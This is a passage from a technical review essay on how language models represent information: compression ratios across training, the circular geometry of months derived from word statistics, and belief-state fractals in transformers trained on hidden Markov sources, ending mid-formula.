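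To obtain the mutual information with the input, they repeat the last step using only the vectors that share a label x, such as the same current token, and calculate

I(X;Z) = H(Z) − Σ p(x) H(Z | X = x).

Suppose the estimator uses only two reference points, and the tokens "dog" and "cat" are equally common. Every "dog" vector gets the weights 0.9 and 0.1, and every "cat" vector gets 0.1 and 0.9. The average over all vectors is 0.5 and 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The average for either token alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the estimate is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The true value is 1 bit, because the vectors distinguish the two tokens perfectly. With a higher temperature, the weights might be 0.6 and 0.4, and the estimate would drop to 0.03 bits even though the vectors hadn't changed.

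Conklin and colleagues use the same data throughout and set the temperature by a formula that depends on the number of dimensions, to compare models of different sizes. They don't claim to measure the true entropy. The pattern they report for training also appeared with 50 reference points and with two other sets of text.

Ideally X would be the entire preceding text, but most long passages occur only once, which would leave too few vectors per label. Conklin and colleagues therefore label each vector with the last one, two, three or four tokens. They use the same number of following tokens for Y, because later positions can draw on the current vector and training also adjusts that vector to help them. At the word "sat" in "the cat sat on the mat", the one-token labels are "sat" for X and "on" for Y, and the two-token labels are "cat sat" and "on the".

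They followed OLMo2, a family of open models with published checkpoints from throughout training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, I(Y;Z) rose first. I(X;Z) started to fall around when the next-token loss began to level off. With one-token labels, I(Y;Z) held steady during this fall, so the ratio moved towards 1. With three- and four-token labels, both quantities fell, and the ratio came even closer to 1. The 32-billion-parameter model also expanded and then compressed. At the end of training, 75 open models from several developers lay fairly near the diagonal.

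The 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 model completed the first phase but not the second, oscillating and slowly moving away from the diagonal. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model must reach a certain size before it can compress a given amount of data. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, also failed to approach the diagonal. In the Pythia family, however, the 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training. Conklin and colleagues point out that the Pythia models saw only about 7.5 per cent as much text as the small OLMo2 model. The smaller Pythia model may have been able to compress that amount, while the larger one may have needed more text to finish expanding.

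This account fits all the results, but Conklin and colleagues proposed it after seeing them, and a theory based on both size and data could also have fit many other outcomes. It would be more convincing if it predicted when a new model would start to compress.

### Compression and benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 open models from six families on six benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. They used one-token labels to measure information about the input and target. They also measured preference information, which is how much a model's vectors reveal about whether human raters preferred or rejected a response. The table gives the rank correlation of each quantity with the average benchmark score. A correlation of 1 would mean that the models rank in the same order on both, and 0 that the two orders are unrelated.

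| Quantity | Correlation with benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Ratio I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z) | 0.52 |
| Information about the input, I(X;Z) | −0.38 |
| Information about the target, I(Y;Z) | 0.08 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

The correlation of 0.52 supports the theory. Conklin and colleagues calculated the ratio on ordinary web text, not on the benchmark questions, yet it still helps predict which models will do well. Among models with similar information about the next token, those that keep less information about the current token tend to score higher, as one would expect if they discard unnecessary information.

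The 47 models are weaker evidence than 47 independent models would be, though, because models in one family often share data, architecture and training methods. The ratio might simply reflect which developers make better choices about these. It also had almost no correlation (0.07) with scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions.

The best predictor in the table is preference information, which concerns one particular distinction that a model represents rather than how optimally it compresses. It correlates with IFEval scores at 0.39. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that raters often preferred the more relevant or correct response, so the quantity may partly measure whether a model can recognise a good answer. They conclude that performance depends on what information a model keeps as well as on how well it compresses. Explaining why one model outperforms another would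 then require studying the content of their representations, which the ratio does not measure.

### How close is a ratio near 1 to the optimum?

The diagonal is a looser limit than the true information-bottleneck frontier, as Conklin and colleagues acknowledge, and the two can be far apart when the target is uncertain. In the example with the four pictures, suppose the target matches the colour only 90 per cent of the time. A representation that keeps exactly the colour is still the simplest one that loses nothing useful, but it carries 1 bit of information about the input and only 0.53 bits about the target. Its ratio is 0.53, so a perfect network would look only about half optimal by this measure. Adding noise to the representation can raise the ratio slightly, but never above 0.64.

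The next token in a text is usually uncertain too. Conklin and colleagues defend using the diagonal by noting that the models keep far less information than the point at which the frontier has to flatten out. On their scale from 0 to 1, that point was about 0.7 for the largest vocabulary they could handle, whereas no model kept more than 0.15 about the current token. But in the picture example, the frontier is below the diagonal from the start, even when little information is kept. Real text contains some nearly certain pairs, such as "Burkina" followed by "Faso", so its frontier might begin close to the diagonal. Checking this would require calculating the frontier, and Conklin and colleagues' numerical method stopped converging for vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens.

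A second difficulty is that the labels for X contain at most four tokens, while the vectors can depend on hundreds. In the "Aunt Sally" example, an induction head copies "Sally" to the second "Aunt" from much earlier in the text. The copied name carries information about the next token, so it adds to I(Y;Z). But the label for X is only "Aunt" or the few words before it, so the name need not add anything to I(X;Z). The diagonal is a strict limit only if X includes everything in the text that affects Z. With short labels, a representation could lie above the diagonal, so a ratio of 1 is not necessarily the optimum.

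When labels are three or four tokens long, a model loses information about the target as well as the input late in training. Conklin and colleagues suggest that this happens because the tokens before a point in a text have nearly the same distribution as those after it, which makes it hard to compress one without the other. In image classification, by contrast, the input is a picture and the target is one of a few categories. They attribute the higher ratio to the training objective, which they think pushes models to represent each token in its context.

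Rare labels can also push the ratio towards 1 whatever the network does. If every label occurred only once in the sample, each conditional entropy would be the entropy of a single vector's weights, and averaging over the labels for X would give the same result as averaging over the labels for Y. The ratio would then be exactly 1, even for a network with random weights. Four-token labels come closest to this case, and Conklin and colleagues treat those estimates as noisy. They consider the three-token estimates reliable because these settle by about 5,000 passages, and they use them to compare model sizes. Rare labels can't fully explain the ratio, since it changes during training, but measuring an untrained copy of the network with the same labels would show how much they contribute.

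Even an accurate measurement of optimality would not identify a network's features. A network that keeps only colour when the target is colour has the same ratio, 1, as a network that keeps only shape when the target is shape. Rotating all the vectors doesn't change the expected estimate, because the reference points are random. Researchers can learn more by supplying labels. Conklin and colleagues did this and found that the information in the smallest OLMo2 model is more about the current token and less about context than in the larger ones. But researchers have to think of the label first, and a positive result has the same limits as a successful probe.

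No other group appears to have repeated these measurements on language models. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) uses the same estimator on networks for a different kind of task, so it does not test the two phases or the link with benchmarks.

### When compression means something else

Other researchers have measured compression in language models differently and reached quite different conclusions. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), including Shwartz-Ziv, compared more than 40 models with human categories. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories from 1970s psychology experiments, such as robins among birds and chairs among furniture. They then used k-means to sort each model's vectors for these items into clusters. The clusters broadly agreed with the human categories, with the best layers averaging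 about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Shani and colleagues then scored both sets of groups by

I(item; group) + β × (average squared distance from an item to the centre of its group),

with β set to 1. A low score means that the groups are simple and that their members are close together. The models' clusters always scored better than the human categories, from which Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively while people preserve nuance.

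The comparison favours the models because k-means chooses clusters to reduce the squared distances in the second term, and Shani and colleagues measured those distances in the model's own space. If a model places "penguin" near "seal", the human category of birds scores worse for including penguins, while k-means can move "penguin" to another cluster. Clusters fitted to a set of vectors should nearly always score better than categories that people formed without seeing those vectors. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether training produces an optimal code or whether human concepts are inefficient.

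Shani and colleagues found no correlation between their score and performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This doesn't contradict Conklin and colleagues, whose ratio concerns predicting text rather than grouping nouns. The claim that good models compress well is therefore incomplete until someone specifies what they compress and for what purpose.

Engineers who send activations from one device to another can measure compression more directly, by counting the bits they need to transmit. *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (de Andrade, Harell and Bajić, 2026) split GPT-2 Small at different layers and trained compression programs, or codecs, to shorten the activations passed from the first part to the second. After the third of the 12 layers, each token's activation vector takes up 12,288 bits uncompressed, and the paper reduced this to about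 150 bits without making the model's predictions worse.

So prediction needs only a small fraction of the detail in an activation. But 150 bits is nearly ten times the 15.6 bits that are enough to identify any token in GPT-2's vocabulary. Some of the extra bits may help predict later tokens, and some probably come from imperfect codecs, so we can't use this figure to determine how close GPT-2 is to the optimum.

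When de Andrade and colleagues split the model at deeper layers, the codecs needed more bits for the same quality of prediction. One might expect fewer bits from Tishby and Zaslavsky's picture of successive layers that discard irrelevant detail, and deeper layers did take fewer bits in ResNet 34, an image network. The deeper transformer layers can't contain more information about the input than the earlier layers, which supply all of it. De Andrade and colleagues attribute the extra bits to the limits of the codecs. As the vectors pass through a transformer, they spread out over a larger volume, and their distribution becomes harder for a codec to learn.

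*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) interprets the layers of networks such as transformers as successive steps of an algorithm that compresses data. De Andrade and colleagues' result shows that these steps don't necessarily make a trained model's activations easier to compress in practice. It doesn't refute the interpretation, which uses its own measure of code length.

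Another difficulty is deciding what a general-purpose model's target is. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed pictures to three models that process both images and text, and asked whether a certain object was present. If the target is the one-word answer, an optimal representation would contain a single bit. But linear probes on the residual stream recovered almost everything the researchers looked for with near-perfect accuracy, including the colours and number of objects the question didn't mention. Some of this information was even recoverable from the scores the models gave their most likely output tokens.

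The models compress very badly if the target is to keep only the information needed to answer that one question. Fedzechkina and colleagues note, however, that a general-purpose model has to be ready for follow-up questions, and they regard the right choice of target as an open question. The colour of a cube in the background doesn't help answer whether the picture contains a sphere, but the model will need it if the user asks about the cube next.

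## Can word statistics predict the shapes that features form?

A compression ratio can't predict how particular features are arranged, but related features in language models often form regular shapes. The months of the year lie in order around a circle, and historical years lie along a curve that ripples through several dimensions. A linear probe can recover latitude and longitude from the activations for place names.

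Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace all three to one property of text. How often two months, years or places appear near each other in writing depends mainly on how far apart they are in time or space. They use this property to calculate the shapes in advance.

### Deriving a circle from word counts

The theory starts with word embeddings, an older kind of language model that gives each word one fixed vector whatever the context. Such models learn only from which words occur near each other. If P_i is the frequency of word i, and P_ij is the frequency with which words i and j occur together, then

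M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½(P_ij + P_i P_j)]

measures how far the pair departs from chance. It is 0 for words that occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 for words that do so three times as often.

Karkada and other colleagues had shown earlier that word2vec, a widely used embedding method, comes close to choosing the vectors w that minimise

Σ_ij (w_i·w_j − M_ij)².

The overlap between two vectors should match the entry in M for that pair of words. Because the vectors have far fewer entries than there are words, they can't match every pair exactly, and the best they can do is keep the strongest eigenmodes of M. An eigenmode is a pattern v, with one number per word, that M rescales without changing its shape:

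Mv = λv.

The factor λ is the eigenvalue. The optimal vectors use the modes with the largest positive eigenvalues. If each mode's pattern v has length 1, word i has the coordinate √λ × v_i along that mode.

Usually a computer has to find the eigenmodes. For months, a symmetry makes this unnecessary, because the entry for two months depends almost entirely on the number of months between them. January and February, for example, have about the same value as November and December. Let C(s) be the value for a separation of s months, and apply M to a wave cos(kx), where x is a month's position in the calendar and the wave fits a whole number of cycles into the year. The result at x is

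Σ_s C(s) cos(k(x + s)) = [Σ_s C(s) cos(ks)] cos(kx).

The sine terms cancel because C is the same for s months ahead and s months back. The wave keeps its shape, so it is an eigenmode, and the sum in square brackets is its eigenvalue. A sine wave of the same frequency has the same eigenvalue, and plotting the sine against the cosine gives a circle.

Four seasons are few enough to work through by hand. Suppose that M is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −0.6 for opposite ones. The eigenmodes are:

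| Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.4 |

We can check the top row by multiplying winter's row of M by the pattern, which gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 + (−0.6) × (−1) + 0 × 0 = 1.6.

Vectors with only two entries can hold only the two modes with eigenvalue 1.6. Scaling each mode's pattern to length 1 and multiplying by √1.6 puts winter at (0.89, 0), spring at (0, 0.89), summer at (−0.89, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.89), so the seasons lie on a circle in calendar order. The overlap is 0.8 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbours and −0.8 for opposites. Adding the two weaker modes would give the exact values. Rotating the circle leaves the overlaps unchanged, so the counts determine its shape but not the individual entries of the vectors.

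Faster waves also fit into the twelve months. In Wikipedia, C falls roughly exponentially as months get further apart, so a wave with n cycles per year has an amplitude proportional to 1/√(1 + π²σ²n²), where σ measures, in half-years, how slowly C falls. When σ is 1, the wave with one cycle per year has almost twice the amplitude of the wave with two. The two strongest components therefore show a circle, and the third bends it into a saddle, like a Pringle. Years don't wrap around as months do, so their waves trace an open curve, and the faster waves add ripples to it.

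The waves also explain why linear probes work. A weighted sum of enough waves approximates a straight line, so a probe can recover a date by adding up components. Karkada and colleagues prove that, with k components, the squared error falls at least roughly as fast as 1/k for a quantity like time and 1/√k for positions on a map.

### How well the shapes match

Karkada and colleagues counted word pairs in 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, using the 25,000 most frequent words. For months and years, they estimated σ from these counts rather than from the embeddings, so they could not adjust it to fit the shapes they saw. The predicted curves closely resemble those in the Wikipedia embeddings and in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They show this agreement in plots but give no overall score. The theory predicts the frequencies and relative amplitudes of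 the waves well, but usually gets their absolute size wrong. The curve for years has small kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss the wars that those years break the symmetry.

Karkada and colleagues calculated the Wikipedia embeddings directly from the eigenmodes of M, so the match with those embeddings tests only whether the counts are symmetrical enough, not whether training finds the optimum. Gemma is a harder test because it has a different training objective and nobody computed its activations from M.

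Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured the fit for months using a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. A function of only the separation between two months accounted for 87 per cent of the variation between pairs. The predicted and actual positions of the months in the embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the researchers shuffled the month labels. They also extended the theory to other symmetries. In Bach's chorales, the statistics of major and minor chords stay nearly the same under transposition, and the embeddings place the chords on circles, as predicted. For stars and other objects in the night sky, the natural waves are those of a sphere, and they found these waves in the activations of five of the seven language models they examined.

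The evidence from maps is weaker. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues chose the parameters of C by eye, though they report that the predicted patterns hardly depend on the choice. They also left out Gemma's strongest component, which reflected whether a state's name took up two tokens. Tokenization also affected the vectors for years. Gemma's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, and the vectors for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are similar even though the years are at least a century apart. Someone who knew only how often the years occur together would not have expected this similarity.

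### A circle without any pairs of months

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on how often months occur together. They describe the test as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but in practice they set the entries of the matrix M to zero for every pair of months and recalculated the embeddings. With 1,000 entries per vector, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and the overlaps between their vectors came close to the deleted values.

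Their explanation is that many other words also depend on the time of year. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" occurs more often near "August". Suppose that at time t in the year, the frequency of each seasonal word i is its usual frequency multiplied by 1 + g(t − t_i), where t_i is the time of year when the word peaks. Then the co-occurrence of any two such words depends only on the gap between their peaks, and the whole seasonal vocabulary shares the same yearly wave. The wave's eigenvalue grows with the number of seasonal words, but the edit alters only 144 entries, so it barely changes the wave.

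Karkada and colleagues tested this with a much smaller matrix that contained the twelve months and ten seasonal words. The circle reappeared without any information about pairs of months. When they used the words "one" to "seventeen" instead, the circle did not reappear. The circle also depends on the limited length of the vectors, because vectors long enough to match every entry of M would also reproduce the zeros.

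This makes the explanation more convincing, because it accounts for a result that the simple version would have predicted incorrectly. It also means that the shape depends on much more of the vocabulary than the twelve month names. However, Karkada and colleagues altered a table of counts and did not retrain a language model on altered text. A stronger test would be to train one on text in which the months follow a different cyclic order, with the seasonal words changed to match, and check whether the months appear around the circle in the new order.

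### What the proof covers

This is a strong optimality explanation for word embeddings. The objective is explicit, the statistics come from the data, and the shape can be derived mathematically without tracing a circuit. Unlike the derivation of a logarithmic code for numbers, it doesn't need to assume a level of noise or a limited range.

The proof does not cover transformers. Gemma is trained to predict the next token from everything before it, and no theorem shows that this training leads to the eigenmodes of M. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn simple statistics, such as those of word pairs, before more complicated ones, and may build on them. That would make a match likely but not certain. *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization* (2026) derives a prediction for part of a language model, the matrix that turns final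 vectors into token scores. The overlap between two weekdays' rows in that matrix should depend mainly on the number of days between them.

The theory doesn't account for context. "May" is also a verb, so in embeddings with one vector per word, it sits apart from the other months. Given the prompt "The month of the year is May", Gemma moves it back towards the circle over successive layers. Architecture also matters. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same text. Both learned number embeddings with the same periodic patterns, but a linear probe could read a number's last digit only from the transformer's embeddings.

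Prieto and colleagues' work on superposition supports the link between co-occurrence and the circle of months, but shows that the training objective can change the shape. They trained their network on 12 artificial features with cyclic correlations. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it stored them as opposite pairs, and as the number of dimensions approached 12, it gave each feature its own direction. In Karkada and colleagues' theory, the circle remains regardless of the number of dimensions, because the overlaps have to match M. Prieto and colleagues' network only has to reproduce its input, and with enough dimensions it does this best when the features don't overlap. It is hard to know which objective better predicts a language model's features without measuring the model.

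A regular shape can also arise without any correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to say in which direction one US city lies from another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no city occurred more often with its neighbours. A linear probe still recovered a map that correctly placed cities the probe had not seen. When they kept only the directions in the network's representations that encoded the coordinates, accuracy fell from 98 to 93 per cent. When they removed those directions instead, it fell to 22 per cent. This network had a map because its task required coordinates. The map inside a language model could come from word statistics, from a need for coordinates, or from both.

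Distances along a curve raise a further difficulty. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) prove that if the similarity of two nearby vectors depends smoothly on the distance between the things they represent, lengths along the curve are proportional to those distances. Dates of the year in an OpenAI embedding model fitted this well. In GPT-2 Small, the years 1900 to 1999 were in the right order but unevenly spaced, with recent years further apart. A scale based on log(2019 − year) fitted much better, with a correlation of 0.99. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

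Modell and colleagues chose the logarithm after the plain scale failed, and chose 2019 because GPT-2 came out that year. The uneven spacing is still a problem for a theory in which only the gap between two years matters. Perhaps writers distinguish more sharply between recent years. If so, the co-occurrence counts should reflect this, and a more detailed version of the theory could predict the uneven spacing.

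### What a model does with the curve

The derivation predicts where the months lie but not how later layers use them. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving halfway around the circle.

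The best evidence comes from activation patching. Copying the relevant part of the activations from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Copying in the other direction made it answer an addition problem with 14, or sometimes 114. The model also distinguished sums of 9 and 21, which both correspond to September and would share a point on a circle. The circle was present at the word "August". But at the end of the question, where the model computes the answer, a circular probe could not reliably find one until several layers after the addition.

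The space between the points on a circle may not represent anything in the model either. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, fitted a smooth ring through the activations for the seven days of the week in the same model. If the ring represented continuous time, a point halfway between Wednesday and Thursday might stand for a later hour. But moving the activation for "Wednesday" halfway to the next day hardly changed the model's prediction of the hour a train would depart. Moving it the same distance off the ring, in a direction that separated late from early times, shifted the prediction by one to two hours. In ordinary text, too, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them. These results are consistent with the theory of Karkada and colleagues, which covers only the positions of the seven words, but they show that even a correctly predicted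 shape can mislead researchers about what the model represents.

In other cases the model does compute with the curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to compute how many characters the current line contains, how long lines can be, and whether the next word will fit. It receives only tokens, so it has to derive the character counts from them.

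Gurnee and colleagues found that character counts from 1 to 150 lie on a rippled curve, mostly within six dimensions of the residual stream. Line widths lie on a similar curve. Some attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The overlap is then greatest when the line is nearly full. One such head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets can together. Later in the model, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so a simple boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

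Interventions support this account. When the researchers replaced the six-dimensional part of the activations with its average for a different count, the model changed its prediction about whether to break the line. Removing that part made predictions worse mainly where a line break should come next.

The mechanism also gives a reason for the curve. If the counts lay on a straight line, a linear operation could only stretch or shift them, so the heads could not rotate one set of counts to line up with the other. Gurnee and colleagues also give an optimality argument for the ripples. They start with 150 vectors, each similar to its neighbours and unrelated to the rest, and find the best approximation in five dimensions. This approximation ripples for the same mathematical reason that the representations of months and years do. But the researchers had to assume how similar neighbouring counts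 should be. They could not have taken this from a table of word pairs, because the character count is not a word in the text.

The researchers could not have worked out what to look for from a general expectation of rippled curves either. They first tried probes and patching alone and made little progress. They hadn't realised that the model keeps the current count separate from the line width, or that it stores the line width only at line breaks. They discovered both through sparse features, which they found without specifying these quantities beforehand.

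Tracing the heads also helped predict an error. Some of the heads that attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", a marker in files that record code changes. Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the line's length. The heads then attended partly to the marker, and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly.

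## Do transformers represent what an ideal predictor would track?

Word-pair statistics give each word the same position in every context. But predicting text also requires tracking things that change from sentence to sentence and aren't stated in any single word, such as who is speaking. For some artificial data sources, researchers can calculate exactly what an ideal predictor would track at every token, then look for it in a trained network.

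### Updating a belief

Suppose a source has two hidden states and emits a 0 or a 1 at each step. It emits a 1 with probability 0.8 in the first state and 0.2 in the second. After each symbol, it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. This is a hidden Markov model. An observer who knows these probabilities but sees only the symbols can't be certain of the state. The best the observer can do is keep a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given all the symbols so far.

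If the observer starts at 0.5 for the first state and then sees a 1, Bayes' rule raises the probability to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The source may switch before it emits again, so the belief in the first state for the next step is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A second 1 raises it to about 0.84. The order of the symbols matters, since the belief is 0.43 after a 1 then a 0, but 0.57 after a 0 then a 1.

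For any number of hidden states, the update is

new belief = ηT_x / (sum of the entries of ηT_x),

where η is the list of current beliefs, x is the symbol, and entry (i, j) of the matrix T_x is the probability that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j.

The observer can forget everything except the belief, because two histories that lead to the same belief imply the same probabilities for the entire future. An ideal predictor must distinguish histories that imply different futures, even when they give the same probabilities for the next symbol, because later predictions may depend on the difference. For recurrent networks, which carry all their memory forward from one step to the next, this follows from a theorem. It is less obvious for transformers, which can retrieve information from earlier positions through attention.

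With three hidden states, a belief is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal probabilities for all three.

### A fractal in the residual stream

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to test whether transformers contain these points. Its main source, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. At each step, it stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter matching its new state with probability 0.85, or each of the other two letters with probability 0.075.

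An observer who starts with equal probabilities and sees an A has beliefs of 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If a B follows, the beliefs become 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. Seeing an A, B or C shrinks the triangle of possible beliefs into a smaller, distorted copy, nearer a different corner for each symbol. Repeated updates produce copies within copies, so the reachable beliefs form a fractal. Anyone who knows the source can draw this fractal without training a network.

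Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter. Its residual stream had 64 dimensions, and its training data contained only letters, with no information about the hidden states. They recorded the activations for every possible sequence of up to ten letters, labelled each one with the belief b that an ideal observer would have, and used ordinary least squares to fit

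b ≈ Wa + c,

where a is the activation vector. When they plotted the fitted beliefs from the last layer, the predicted fractal appeared. The mean squared error was 0.0004, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.02.

A flexible enough fit might produce a fractal from almost any set of vectors, so Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the sequences and refitted. All the points then collapsed to the centre of the triangle. A fit to a fifth of the data worked about as well on the rest. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, as the network's predictions improved.

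If a transformer's final vector almost always identifies the prompt, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved, then some decoder can recover anything that depends on the prompt, including the belief. So it is unsurprising that the activations contain the belief, but more interesting that a linear decoder is enough to recover it. Mess3 is an easy case, however, because the belief and the next-letter probabilities determine each other. For example, the probability that the next letter is A is about 0.11 plus 0.66 times the belief in the first state. Any network that predicts Mess3 well must therefore have an equivalent of the belief at its output, though not necessarily in linear form, since its scores are logarithms of probabilities.

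A second source, RRXOR, separates belief states from next-token predictions. It repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. After the first bit, the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1 regardless of the first, but a predictor still needs the first bit to predict the third. Distances between the fitted points matched distances between belief states (R² of 0.95) much better than distances between next-token predictions (0.31). Shai and colleagues had fitted the points to the belief states, which favours this result, but the fit could only succeed if the activations distinguished belief states that give the same prediction for the next bit.

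However, Shai and colleagues found the RRXOR beliefs in linear form only when they combined the activations from all the layers. A transformer with hand-chosen weights can solve RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Good prediction therefore doesn't require a linear representation, and the one that Shai and colleagues found is a result of training.

### Does the network use the belief?

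Shai and colleagues did not test whether changing the belief inside the network changes its predictions. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) tested this on the same Mess3 network and found that an ordinary least-squares probe mostly reads directions that have no effect on the output.

The problem comes from how least squares chooses its weights. For each independent direction of variation in the activations, the weight is

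covariance with the belief / variance of the activations.

A direction with covariance 0.5 and variance 5 gets a weight of 0.1. A direction in which the activations hardly vary, with covariance and variance both 0.00001, gets a weight of 1. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, in effect adds a constant to every variance. With a constant of 0.01, the first weight stays close to 0.1 and the second falls to about 0.001.

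Emneby and colleagues used each probe to move the network's activations from one belief to another, then compared the resulting predictions with those the new belief implies. The least-squares probe had the smallest error in reading the belief, but moving activations along its directions barely changed the output. The ridge regression probe's squared error in reading the belief was about 40 times larger, yet using it to move activations changed the predictions almost exactly as the theory requires. The mean squared error of the changed predictions was 0.002, compared with 0.214 for the least-squares probe.

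This is good evidence that the network uses the belief, and it shows how a probe can find the correct shape in the wrong place. But Emneby and colleagues intervened just before the network calculates its output, where the belief in Mess3 is equivalent to the next-letter prediction, so their result doesn't show that earlier layers update a belief from one letter to the next.

Accurate decoding alone is not evidence that a network has learned to track beliefs. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained 15 small transformers on sources with four hidden states and six symbols. Linear probes accounted for 78 to 93 per cent of the variation in the ideal beliefs, depending on how clearly the symbols revealed the states. However, the probes did about as well on untrained transformers, and a probe that used only the last four symbols did as well or better. This is probably because these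 beliefs depend mostly on recent symbols, which even random layers pass along. These findings don't refute Shai and colleagues' result, because the fit in their network did improve with training.

Abdullah X also replaced activations with others from the same network. Predictions changed more when the replacement corresponded to a different hidden state than when it corresponded to the same one. This difference was about a hundred times smaller when the symbols revealed little about the states than when they revealed a lot.

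### Finding a position on a grid

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studies a walker that takes 20 steps on a square grid, each left, right, up or down, and must finish at a fixed point. All paths that do so are equally likely. To predict the remaining moves, an ideal predictor needs only the walker's current position and the number of steps taken, which are more familiar quantities than a belief. For example, if the walker must return to its start and is three squares to the right and one up after eight steps, the best predictions for the next move are 0.39 for left, 0.28 for down, 0.19 for up and 0.14 for right.

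The researchers trained transformers with one or two layers on three versions of this task: one with a single possible endpoint, one with two, and one with obstacles. The networks received only the moves and reached the lowest possible loss on all three. After the first attention step, the residual stream linearly encoded the position (x, y) divided by the number of steps t, together with log t. Near the output, it encoded quantities that determine the probabilities of the next move.

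The second finding was almost inevitable, as the researchers acknowledge, because a transformer calculates its scores linearly from its final activations. They also tested the first finding, which was not inevitable, by reversing the usual probe and predicting the activations from the three quantities. These accounted for 86 to 99 per cent of the variation in the activations. The position is therefore most of what the residual stream contains at that point, whereas in an ordinary probing result it might be only one readable item among many.

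They also worked out how the attention head finds the position. It averages the vectors for all the moves so far, giving each nearly equal weight. The vectors for left and right point in opposite directions, as do those for up and down, so the average is proportional to the walker's displacement divided by t.

The network represents more than it needs to predict the next move. In the version with obstacles, the residual stream after attention distinguishes three positions that have identical next-move probabilities but different futures. One explanation is that an ideal predictor must distinguish them. Another is that attention finds the position so easily that the network would represent it anyway. The second explanation fits the finding that networks trained on different versions had nearly the same activations after attention and diverged only when the MLP converted the position into predictions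 for each version.

The researchers also trained 60 recurrent networks, which reached the same loss. Both kinds of network had to track the position to predict optimally, and linear probes could read it from both. The transformers isolated it in a separate stage, while the recurrent networks mixed it with other information.

### How attention changes Bayes' rule

Each exact belief update uses the result of the previous one, so an observer has to process the symbols in order. But attention processes all positions in parallel, and in the first layer it can only add up contributions from individual tokens, without calculating intermediate beliefs. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) derives what a network does under this restriction.

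Their formula starts from the belief π that an observer would have without seeing any symbols, and adds a separate correction for each one:

constrained belief = π + Σ (belief given only that symbol − π).

In the two-state example, π is 0.5 and a single 1 raises the belief to 0.74, a correction of 0.24. The source can switch states at each later step, so each step multiplies the correction by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. After two 1s, the total is 0.5 + 0.24 + 0.8 × 0.24 = 0.93. A 0 has the same effect as a 1 but with the opposite sign.

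| Symbols so far | Exact belief | Constrained belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 1, 1 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.86 | 1.09 |
| 1, 0 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

Adding the corrections separately counts the same evidence too many times, and after three 1s the result is not even a possible probability.

The next step is to match the formula to the parts of an attention head. At position d, the head adds

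Σ_s A_{d,s} v_s

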